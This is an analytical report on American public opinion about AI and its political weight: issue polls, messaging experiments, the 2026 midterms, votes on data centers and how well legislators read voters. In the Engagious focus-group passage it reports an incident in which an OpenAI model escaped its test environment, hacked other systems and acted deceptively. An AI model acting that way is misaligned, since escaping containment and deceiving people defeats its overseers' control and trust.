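Personal experience and an organized workforce are not enough to put an issue first. Education has both, but it ranked seventh among specific issues in AP-NORC's December poll, which let people name up to five. In that poll, 16% named education or student debt, down from 22% in 2023. When people could name only one issue, as in the Navigator and Pew polls, education did about as badly as AI.

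Education only weakly meets several of the usual conditions for a high public priority. Most US households have no child at school, so they pay for schools only as one of several taxes. Parents are reminded of schools every day, but many like the one their own child attends. Voters disagree about whether to spend more money, set stricter standards or offer a choice of private schools, and school boards, governors and Congress share responsibility.

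Legislators return to education whatever voters tell pollsters, mostly because they have to. State constitutions require legislatures to provide public schools, and state and local governments pay most of the cost, so the school budget comes up every year or two. Congress votes on federal education money every year and has rewritten the main federal schools law several times since 1965, most recently in 2015. Teachers' unions take part in these debates each time. The largest, the National Education Association, has close to three million members, with some in every legislator's district.

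AI has nothing like this. If a legislature passes no school budget, schools eventually run out of money, but if it passes no AI law, companies carry on as before. The difference in legislative attention between education and AI therefore comes largely from what happens when legislators do nothing, not from how often voters name each as the top issue. A standing AI agency with its own budget and staff would bring AI back before legislators each year, although a yearly vote on its funding is much less than a law that restricts companies.

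Voters may still influence education policy in a way these polls miss. Politicians probably expect voters to react strongly if schools close or lose teachers. This would be latent opinion, a view most voters are not acting on now but could if a political opponent or an event drew their attention to it. Voters may also have latent opinions about AI, but politicians have much less experience of what triggers them.

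### Why AI seems remote

Psychological distance is the sense that something is far off in time or place, is unlikely, or will happen to other people. A 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities showed distance in time. According to *Effective AI Outreach*, 22% of US adults considered extinction caused by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, but only 9% within 10. An estimated 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. These figures are old, and worry about AI has probably grown since, but they show that people can believe in a terrible danger and rarely think about it.

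People also expect the harm to affect others more than themselves. Two-thirds of Battiston and colleagues' control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Yet reading the pessimistic statement did not make participants think that their own jobs were more at risk. They seemed to worry about the labor market in general.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid thinking about their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic. They also engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Research on other subjects supports all three reasons, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for AI.

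Engagious' focus groups give some reason to favor the last explanation. In July 2026, the groups heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, new groups heard about a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed implausible to them. If fear of death had been the main obstacle, a more frightening story should not have helped. But focus groups are small. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for example by openly acknowledging that the risk sounds like science fiction, so the improvement may have had several causes.

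Longer exposure may reduce the distance too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while no self-described experts raised theirs and 20% lowered them. The participants had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no control group. The result is weak evidence about the average voter, who will not attend such an event.

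People's unfamiliarity with how AI works is a weaker explanation for its low priority than it seems. Battiston and colleagues asked how chatbots such as ChatGPT work and offered three answers. Only 24% chose the correct one, prediction, which is fewer than the third expected from guessing. Many people evidently misunderstood the technology, for example as a copy of the human brain. But hardly anyone can explain how an insurer sets a premium either, and people still worry about premiums. They understand how a premium affects them, whereas the effects of AI are less clear.

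Doubt about government can't explain AI's low rank by itself, because health care ranked high despite the same doubt. In AP-NORC's December poll, only 11% of adults were very or extremely confident that the federal government could make progress on the country's important problems. Doubt may lower AI's rank more because people remember having cheaper insurance but have never seen a government solve the problems AI raises. In Engagious' groups, some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly. Conservatives mistrusted the idea of "more regulation" but were more receptive to specific measures, such as requiring companies to report worrying incidents.

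### Whether talk of extinction hides nearer harms

Some critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

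Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about extinction and other existential risks from AI, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. To keep the headlines consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

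The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed ratings, according to Hoes and Gilardi. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.31 |
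| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. A drop of 0.42 in Study 2 was very close to significant and would have supported the critics, but it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but expected roughly equal impact from both if they happened. So the difficulty seems to be that people doubt a catastrophe will happen.

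As with other concern questions, participants could express one worry without giving up another. Newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so a campaign about extinction could still displace one about biased hiring software. But the experiments are good evidence that readers don't worry less about one risk because they have read about the other, at least after five headlines.

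### Which messages move people

People can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without being willing to do anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20–21, 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the strongest and weakest of four randomly selected messages. The survey collected nearly 16,000 answers, and each message appeared about 3,500 times.

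Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and the three on that theme had the most consistent scores. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. But the method measures only relative strength, so even the strongest message might have influenced hardly anyone. The test had no control group and did not measure what people did afterward, so it has no effect size to compare with those in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

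The wording of the messages also affected their scores. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for its theme. Only three messages covered existential risk, and a better one might have scored higher. None of the three could have described the Hugging Face incident, which happened months later.

A British experiment gives some support to the low score for extinction. According to *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, extinction scored 14, the lowest of all. Jobs scored only 58, although they ranked first in the American test. The two tests differed in country, method and the set of harms covered, and the American one had no environmental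 message. Advocates can therefore be more confident that extinction is a weak message for the general public than that jobs are the best one.

Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the result, since Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation and the paper recommends a communication strategy. Campaigners would win public support by appealing to worries about jobs and children, then use it to obtain general safeguards, such as testing before release and independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit that legislators might pass only age limits for chatbots. Engagious' findings make the strategy a little more plausible, since participants in its first round supported all six proposed measures, including an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

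A message that fails with the public may still work with legislators. According to *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, a three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded over 100 parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures by making the case about catastrophic risk. Legislators may be easier to persuade because they can hear the whole argument in person and ask questions. We can't compare this with a similar effort about jobs or children, though, which might have persuaded just as many. Support inside government can also disappear when the government changes. Transformer counts President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the successes of this insider approach, but the Trump administration rescinded it.

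## Whether concern about AI changes votes

Worrying about AI doesn't necessarily change how someone votes. For an issue to change a vote, the voter must have a view on what government should do, care about it, and see a difference between the candidates on it. That difference must also matter more to the voter than party loyalty and the other issues in the race. For example, a Republican who wants both strict AI rules and lower taxes will usually vote for the Republican candidate.

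### How 70% becomes 0.35%

These invented numbers show how quickly the conditions shrink a large group.

| Voters who | Share of the row above | Share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|
| worry about AI | – | 70% |
| could let AI decide their vote | 5% | 3.5% |
| see a difference between the candidates on AI | half | 1.75% |
| would switch candidates because of it | a fifth | 0.35% |

If 300,000 people vote in a House district, about 1,050 of them would switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them changes by up to 2,100 votes, or 0.7 percentage points. If a quarter of the switchers move toward the candidate who is friendlier to AI companies, the net effect halves. People who would otherwise have stayed home count half as much as switchers, since they add a vote to one side without removing one from the other.

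This is enough to decide a very close race. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. But few races are that close, and when one is, campaigners for almost any issue can claim to have decided it.

AI could matter more in a primary, where the candidates belong to the same party, so party loyalty doesn't stop voters from switching. If everyone in the example who saw a difference acted on it, 1.75% of voters would switch and the gap between the candidates would change by 3.5 points. Voters who care most about AI may also live close together, for example around a planned data center, and so make up a much larger share of one district than of the country.

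More worry would change few votes by itself. If the share of voters who are worried rose from 70% to 90%, the share switching their vote would rise only from 0.35% to 0.45%. Doubling the share of worried voters for whom AI could be decisive, from 5% to 10%, would raise it to 0.7%. Campaigners therefore have more to gain from making worried voters care more, or from getting candidates to take different positions, than from alarming the remaining 30%.

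### What voters said in November 2026

The largest survey of the midterms was the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The poll found that about 4 in 10 voters considered the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for everything else. These figures can't show how few voters would have chosen AI unless it was one of the answers offered.

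Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, says in Mills (2026) that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in the firm's post-election survey, at 1%. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

These answers are compatible, since voters can want a crackdown from a party they voted for because of grocery prices. Support for a crackdown suggests that Democrats could act against AI companies without annoying many people, but that doesn't mean they would lose votes if they didn't act.

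A larger post-election poll, of 3,000 midterm voters, shows a similar split between opinions and votes. In *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), voters chose up to five issues that had most affected their vote for Congress. Inflation and the cost of living led with 60%, followed by jobs and the economy (39%), health care (34%), Social Security and Medicare (33%), government corruption (33%) and immigration (30%). AI was not among these leading answers, although voters could choose it alongside four other issues.

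In Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), the same voters also chose between opposing positions on several policies. More regulation of AI's risks led by 48 points, and rules to stop data centers from raising energy costs led by 50. The progressive position on health care led by only 36 points, 68% to 32%, yet health care affected far more votes. Navigator is a progressive group, and its wording may have made the AI and data center positions more appealing, but it had the same motive to do so for health care.

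AI had also ranked low in June. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%. Across both choices, the cost of living had 46%, climate and the environment had 6%, and taxes had 4%, the same as AI.

Data centers look much more important in the exit poll, where they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This doesn't contradict Cygnal's 1%, because one voter can have many major factors. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters how important candidates' views on data centers would be to their vote. Only 26% answered "very important", and another 45% "somewhat important". The campaign may have raised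 the issue's importance between May and November, but the questions differ too much to be sure.

Voters may also call an issue a "major factor" when it only confirmed a choice they had already made. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. Some of these Republicans presumably cared a good deal about the issue, but it didn't outweigh party and their other concerns.

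### Whether it was "the AI election"

In *Was this the AI election?*, published in the newsletter *Transformer* a few days before the vote, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) considered whether AI would influence how people voted. AI safety groups insisted that it would, and industry-backed groups denied it. Hashim and colleagues thought the answer was somewhere in between.

They accept that very few voters put AI first. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll that let people answer in their own words, less than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote, against 22% for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. If half of these people saw a difference between the candidates and a fifth of those switched, as in the invented example, under 0.05% of voters would switch based on the first poll and 0.3% based on the second. People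 who put AI first are probably more willing to switch than that, but even if all of them did, they would be less than 0.5% of voters based on the first poll.

However, AI ranked above crime, guns and racism in a separate *Times*/Siena poll of battleground states, and above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Hashim and colleagues argue that guns and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters either, yet each has enough single-issue voters to swing elections. They quote Brad Carson, who leads a network of political committees that campaign for AI safety, as saying politics is about "stitching together intense voters". The comparison is only partly convincing, because the two parties have taken opposite sides on guns and abortion for decades, so a voter who cares about either issue knows whom to support. On AI, half of adults in July agreed with neither party.

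Their better evidence is what campaigns did. The committee that helps elect House Democrats mentioned AI or data centers in almost half of key battleground races in its "redbox", a public web page of suggested messages for outside groups' ads. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics by Democratic ad spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races aired ads against tech companies or data centers.

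Campaigns have their own polling and a strong interest in not wasting money, so their choices are better evidence than an advocacy group's predictions. But many of these messages had little to do with AI. The redbox attacks focused on Republicans who had backed a bill giving data center developers $80 billion in tax breaks, and a candidate could make the same attack about tax breaks for oil companies. A Montana ad in which safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction was a clearer test of fear of AI itself, though one ad can't show whether that message works.

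After the election, Hashim concluded that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Chow saw a larger effect, writing in TIME that opposition to data centers helped shape key races (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). PBS News reported that Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans after campaigning hard against data centers (*Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

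This evidence is hard to interpret because Democrats won nearly everywhere, including Kansas and South Carolina, and in a year like that almost any Democratic message looks successful. When Navigator asked voters what message they had wanted to send, 27% called for change and 24% expressed opposition to Trump. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) likewise describes most voters in the AP Voter Poll as exhausted by Trump. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, also lost, but the same national swing could explain those losses.

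AI almost certainly did not decide which party controls Congress. Hashim expected Democrats to have as many as 261 House seats, 43 more than a majority, so AI would have had to win them dozens of seats to make the difference. According to Navigator, about 6% of midterm voters voted for Trump in 2024 and for a Democrat in 2026. If AI had moved 0.35% of the electorate in that direction, it would account for about one in 17 of these switchers. That many votes could have decided a few close districts, and the available polls could easily miss a shift that small.

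Ohio's Senate race is better evidence that concern about AI changes votes. The Republican, Jon Husted, had spent years recruiting data centers to the state, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, so voters who disliked them had a reason to prefer his opponent, Sherrod Brown. Brown won, and CBS News (2026) reports that Ohioans who opposed a data center in their community voted for him. But Brown also led by a wide margin among people who thought the economy was bad. Many of them probably also opposed data centers, so the exit poll can't separate the two reasons.

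Party also affects these comparisons. In an October CNBC poll, 80% of Democrats opposed an AI data center near their home and 4% supported one, while 24% of Republicans and Republican-leaning voters supported one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Opponents of data centers would therefore have favored Democrats even if the subject had changed nobody's vote. It would be more useful to compare Democrats who ran ads about data centers with Democrats in similar districts who didn't, though that would need care because campaigns tend to run such ads where they expect them to work.

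### When both candidates are against data centers

Voters can't use an issue to choose between two candidates who agree on it, and in 2026 politicians of both parties attacked data centers. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, ran ads calling his opponent "data center David Crowley", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won, both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Their shifts suggest that they thought the issue could lose them votes, but shifting also gave voters less reason to change their vote.

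Even so, Democrats seem to have gained an advantage on the subject. They led by 21 points on AI data centers among battleground voters in an exit poll by Hart Research for Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Voters may have seen a clearer difference between the parties on data centers than they had on AI policy in July, or they may have preferred Democrats on most issues that autumn. Navigator found that voters thought Democrats were more focused than Republicans on living costs, by 20 points, and on health care, by 21. The questions differ, but a 21-point lead was not unusual for Democrats in 2026.

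Primaries are a better test because the candidates share a party. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reports that William Lawrence, a Democrat in Michigan's 7th congressional district, had not planned to campaign on data centers, but voters kept bringing them up and developers proposed four in the district after he entered the race. Lawrence beat two more moderate Democrats. In Wyoming, the Republican Chuck Gray won a House primary after running ads that promised to "stop data centers". But Francesca Hong, who made a moratorium a major part of her campaign for governor of Wisconsin, lost the Democratic nomination to Crowley. Three races are too few to establish a pattern, and the candidates differed in many other ways.

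Some people planned to vote on the issue. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds* (2026) describes two mothers in Hilliard, Ohio, whose top concern as voters was data centers. They belong to an issue public, a group of people who care strongly about one issue, though theirs is probably data centers near home more than AI in general.

### Ballots with only one issue

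Data centers did far worse when voters decided on them directly. On November 3, the side that wanted to limit development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online reference work on US elections. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures in favor of data centers, seven of which were only advisory. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require review of certain developments, including data centers.

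Most of the votes were not close. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47 measures that day, a higher total partly because it includes more votes in Maine. The side favoring restriction won 46 of them, with a median winning share of about 77%. By coincidence, Ballotpedia also reached a total of 46 out of 47, but for the whole year up to November 13 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

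A ballot measure removes most of the obstacles that keep an opinion from affecting a vote. It lets voters decide one issue separately from the economy, immigration and Trump. It normally carries no party label, and the two choices are clearly different. Voters don't need to care much, because a mild objection counts as much as a strong one and they are already at the polling place. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, sees little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. Republicans could vote for their party's candidates and against a data center on the same ballot.

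The measures therefore show what people prefer, but not how much they would give up for it. A politician who sees 77% support for a ban can't infer that even 7% of voters would vote against a candidate for opposing it. The measures do let voters bypass politicians. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. Residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80% of voters overturned the decision, though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by then.

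These places are not a random sample of the country. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, reports that citizens' petitions put 31 of the 38 measures known in September on the ballot. Measures are therefore most likely where somebody has proposed a data center and opponents are already organized. By Lundry's count, about 260,000 people voted on the November measures, whereas more than 100 million people nationwide voted in each of the two previous midterms.

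But selection doesn't seem to explain the size of the defeats. Among Americans with an opinion in Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% opposed a data center in their community, the same as the median result in Lundry's count. In the CNBC poll, the figure was 83% (63% of all respondents were opposed and 13% in favor). So the towns that voted were probably not much more hostile to data centers than other places would be if someone proposed one there.

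A data center is also unusually easy to oppose. It is in a specific place, where people can see and sometimes hear it, and it often needs local permission. Neighbors bear the noise and the demand on the power grid, while most users of the AI models it runs live elsewhere. By contrast, a township can't vote on whether a company in California should train a frontier model, and its residents wouldn't notice the training.

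Wording affected the results somewhat. Lundry found that the side favoring restriction averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that didn't. But one of the nine was in Harwood, a small town where about 75% of the 430 voters rejected the restriction. The other eight averaged about 69%, so Harwood accounts for much of the gap.

### Bills, water or AI

People can vote against a data center because they fear AI, because they fear a higher electricity bill, or because they don't want a huge windowless building next door. Lundry argues that the midterms were about affordability and that data centers were the most visible part of that issue. Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* gives this some support. In battleground districts, 37% of people blamed utility companies for rising utility costs, and 33% blamed industries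 that use a lot of energy, such as data centers, cryptocurrency and AI. That 33% is a large group, but it is much smaller than the share who oppose a local data center, so bills can't be the only reason for the opposition.

Environmental worries probably account for some of the difference. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that most Americans expected data centers to harm the environment and local resources, although few said they knew a lot about them. In September, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the past year.

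Trump's strongest supporters provide the best evidence that people can oppose a data center without fearing AI. In the CNBC poll, nearly 55% of people who identified with his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Yet 40% opposed a data center less than 10 miles away, while 29% supported one. So at least about a quarter of the group wanted development to continue but did not support a data center nearby.

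Other observers see broader anxiety behind the votes. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes fights over land use as a proxy for worry about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, also from Brookings, adds resentment of tech billionaires and low corporate taxes. Persily thinks general fears about AI affected how people saw data centers, but warns against treating objections about electricity and water as irrational. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard voters complain less about specific things AI had done than about a world moving too fast for them to control.

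These are informed impressions, and none of them measures how many votes each motive produced. Buchanan's focus groups suggest that some people may instead see no benefit to themselves in data centers, so a fairly small nuisance is enough to make them vote no, even if they aren't especially afraid of AI or their next power bill. Participants called data centers "soulless" and complained that "nobody actually works" in them, and some wondered whether they would increase surveillance. When the moderator explained that data centers also support services such as GPS and Netflix, some replied that these already worked fine.

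Pollsters could separate concern about AI from concern about electricity bills by asking people about the same data center under different conditions. If opposition fell sharply when the developer guaranteed lower bills, cost would be the main reason for it. If people objected much less to an equally large data center that stored bank records, the main reason would be AI. The difference matters for legislation because officials can address an objection about bills by making data centers pay for their own power, which would not change frontier models.

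The votes may still affect AI development, whatever the voters intended. According to Hashim, the morning after the election Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. The moratoriums would slow some companies or send them to other states and countries, but would not require any of them to test a model before releasing it.

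## What elected officials believe and what they stand to gain

Voters can stop a data center themselves where a local ballot allows it. For almost every other kind of AI rule, they depend on legislators, who are more likely to act if they think voters care and if acting would earn them some credit.

### What congressional staff think matters to voters

In April 2026, the news outlet Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff to name the three issues that would matter most to Americans in the midterms. In its survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, 74% the economy and 37% health care. Only 6% named AI or data centers.

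The staff had the order about right, since Navigator's survey the next month also put living costs far ahead of AI. The 87-point gap in the staff survey reflects how many staffers put each issue in the top three, not how many voters they thought cared about it. If every staffer had known Navigator's results, living costs would have scored 100% and AI zero. The survey therefore shows that staff agreed on what came first, but not how far behind they thought AI was.

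The 6% also represents very few people. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) had 85 respondents. If the April survey was about as large, roughly five of its respondents named AI.

Party seems to affect how staff see the public. Among Democratic staffers, 55% named health care as a top-three issue for voters, compared with 20% of Republican staffers, although both groups were asked about the same Americans. Republicans were more than twice as likely to name energy. The parties barely differed on AI, at 7% and 5%.

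Legislatures can pass laws on subjects that aren't top issues for voters. According to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 94% of the staff surveyed expected Congress to renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Presumably few candidates expected to win or lose on surveillance law, but some of the Act's powers were due to expire, so Congress faced a deadline, as legislatures do with school budgets.

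The staff might have answered differently a few months later. PBS News reported that by late August, candidates were racing to shape policy on data centers.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Officials can worry about AI themselves and still do little about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials of counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Over that year, the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Republicans moved most, from 43% to 68%, while Democrats went from 75% to 84%, which halved the gap between the parties to 16 points.

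The officials also became more pessimistic about AI. In 2022 they were evenly divided on whether its overall effect up to 2100 would be good or bad. A year later, 55% expected it to be bad and 22% good. Large majorities across the two surveys expected more surveillance and misinformation, and 48% expected fewer jobs in their community, while 17% expected more.

Yet 57% of these officials thought their local government was unlikely to make AI policy in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Many local governments have since had to decide whether to allow a data center, though officials may not have considered that AI policy in 2023.

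The surveys are useful evidence that politicians' views can change quickly, even though the surveys are old for this subject and local officials can't regulate frontier models. ChatGPT was probably a large part of the reason for the change, but Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other events of that year.

### How well politicians know their voters

Politicians who want to follow public opinion may misjudge it. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) reports an October 2014 survey of candidates for state legislatures across the United States. Of those invited, 1,803 responded, or about 21%. Each candidate estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with several policies. Broockman and Skovron compared these estimates with a national survey of 56,200 people that had asked about the same policies in almost the same words.

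| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always allowed as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Employers may refuse to cover birth control | 44% | 47% |
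| Police may question suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% |

The politicians overestimated support for the conservative position on all seven policies. Republicans made larger errors, but Democrats erred in the same direction, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation. Politicians in close races were no more accurate. The politicians' guesses rose with actual support, so they knew which districts were more liberal than others, but they judged districts across the range to be more conservative than they were.

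Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians mistake the people they hear from for the public. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted the office of their member of the House. Republican politicians heard from fellow Republicans most of all. This explanation fits the pattern but rests on correlations. It also implies that the bias could shrink or reverse when different people start contacting them, so politicians in 2026 may no longer err in the same direction.

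Staff in Congress made similar mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey that asked 101 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other top policy aides from 91 offices to guess local opinion on five issues. Of these aides, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun buyers, and 78% underestimated support for limiting carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican overestimated it.

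More than 80% of the staff considered constituents' opinions or messages extremely or very important to the advice they gave. In interviews, they described logging every call, letter and email in a database and reviewing the most common issues at weekly meetings. This is a fairly good way to learn what people who contact Congress think, but it misses voters who worry about AI and never contact anyone.

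Staff tended to guess worse if their own opinions differed from those of constituents, or if they relied more on business and conservative groups than on liberal and mass-membership ones. In an experiment by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, staff considered a letter about policy more representative of constituents' views when it came from a business than when it came from ordinary constituents. The response rate was only 9.6%, and Democrats were somewhat overrepresented, but the responding offices otherwise looked much like Congress as a whole.

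People outside politics make the same kind of error. In a Niskanen Center interview about a later study, a researcher describes a large "false consensus effect", in which elites believe that the public agrees with them. The study gave less support to the idea that elites generally think the public is more conservative than it is, so false consensus may be the more lasting of the two biases.

One reasonable objection to all of this research is that survey answers may be a poor guide to how people would vote after a campaign. Broockman and Skovron estimate that background checks for gun sales had over 70% support in every state legislative district. But in 2016 Nevada's voters approved them for private sales by only about one percentage point, and Maine's voters rejected them. A politician who guessed 48% support may have been closer to the result of such a vote than the survey was.

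Whether a legislator can trust polls about AI depends on the policy. On data centers, the median result in Lundry's count of local ballots was about the same as in national polls, so a legislator could reasonably have trusted the polls. No comparable vote has tested the 86% support for AI safety standards, and a well-funded opposition campaign might reduce that support a good deal.

None of these studies asked about AI, but their findings suggest how legislators might misjudge public opinion on it. Legislators who are enthusiastic about the technology, or who hear about it mainly from companies, probably underestimate support for regulation. A legislator who gets constant calls about a proposed data center may overestimate how much the rest of the district cares. All these studies measure errors about what voters want, which is little help in estimating how many will base their vote on the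 issue.

### Telling legislators what voters want

If legislators' ignorance of public opinion is part of the problem, showing them a poll should help. Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested this in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* In the summer of 2008, they surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

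This evidence is unusually strong because legislators were randomly assigned to receive the results and the outcome was a real vote. Informed legislators might have told their colleagues, which could complicate the finding. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014) at first concluded that they had, and that the total effect was twice as large as Butler and Nickerson reported. Coppock's 2016 correction, which fixed a coding error, found too little evidence to conclude that there was any spillover, and Butler and Nickerson's result doesn't depend on spillover.

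A larger attempt had much less success. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 state legislators to look up constituents' opinions on a website. Only 11% did so in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Legislators who looked were no better at estimating what their constituents thought.

According to an earlier write-up of Kalla and Porter's first experiment, the site covered eight issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and gun background checks, and each legislator could see polling on four of them. Half the legislators could see figures for their own district, and the other half only figures for their region of the country, which should have told them little about their own voters. Afterward, legislators estimated local opinion on all eight issues. Their average error was about 18 percentage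 points with district figures, 16 with regional figures and 18 with no figures.

Those averages come from only about 57 legislators, if 11% of the legislators logged in and 22% of those answered the later survey. The data could not rule out a reduction in error of up to 6 points, a third of the total. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that information has no effect on legislators who read it, but much better evidence that most legislators won't seek it out.

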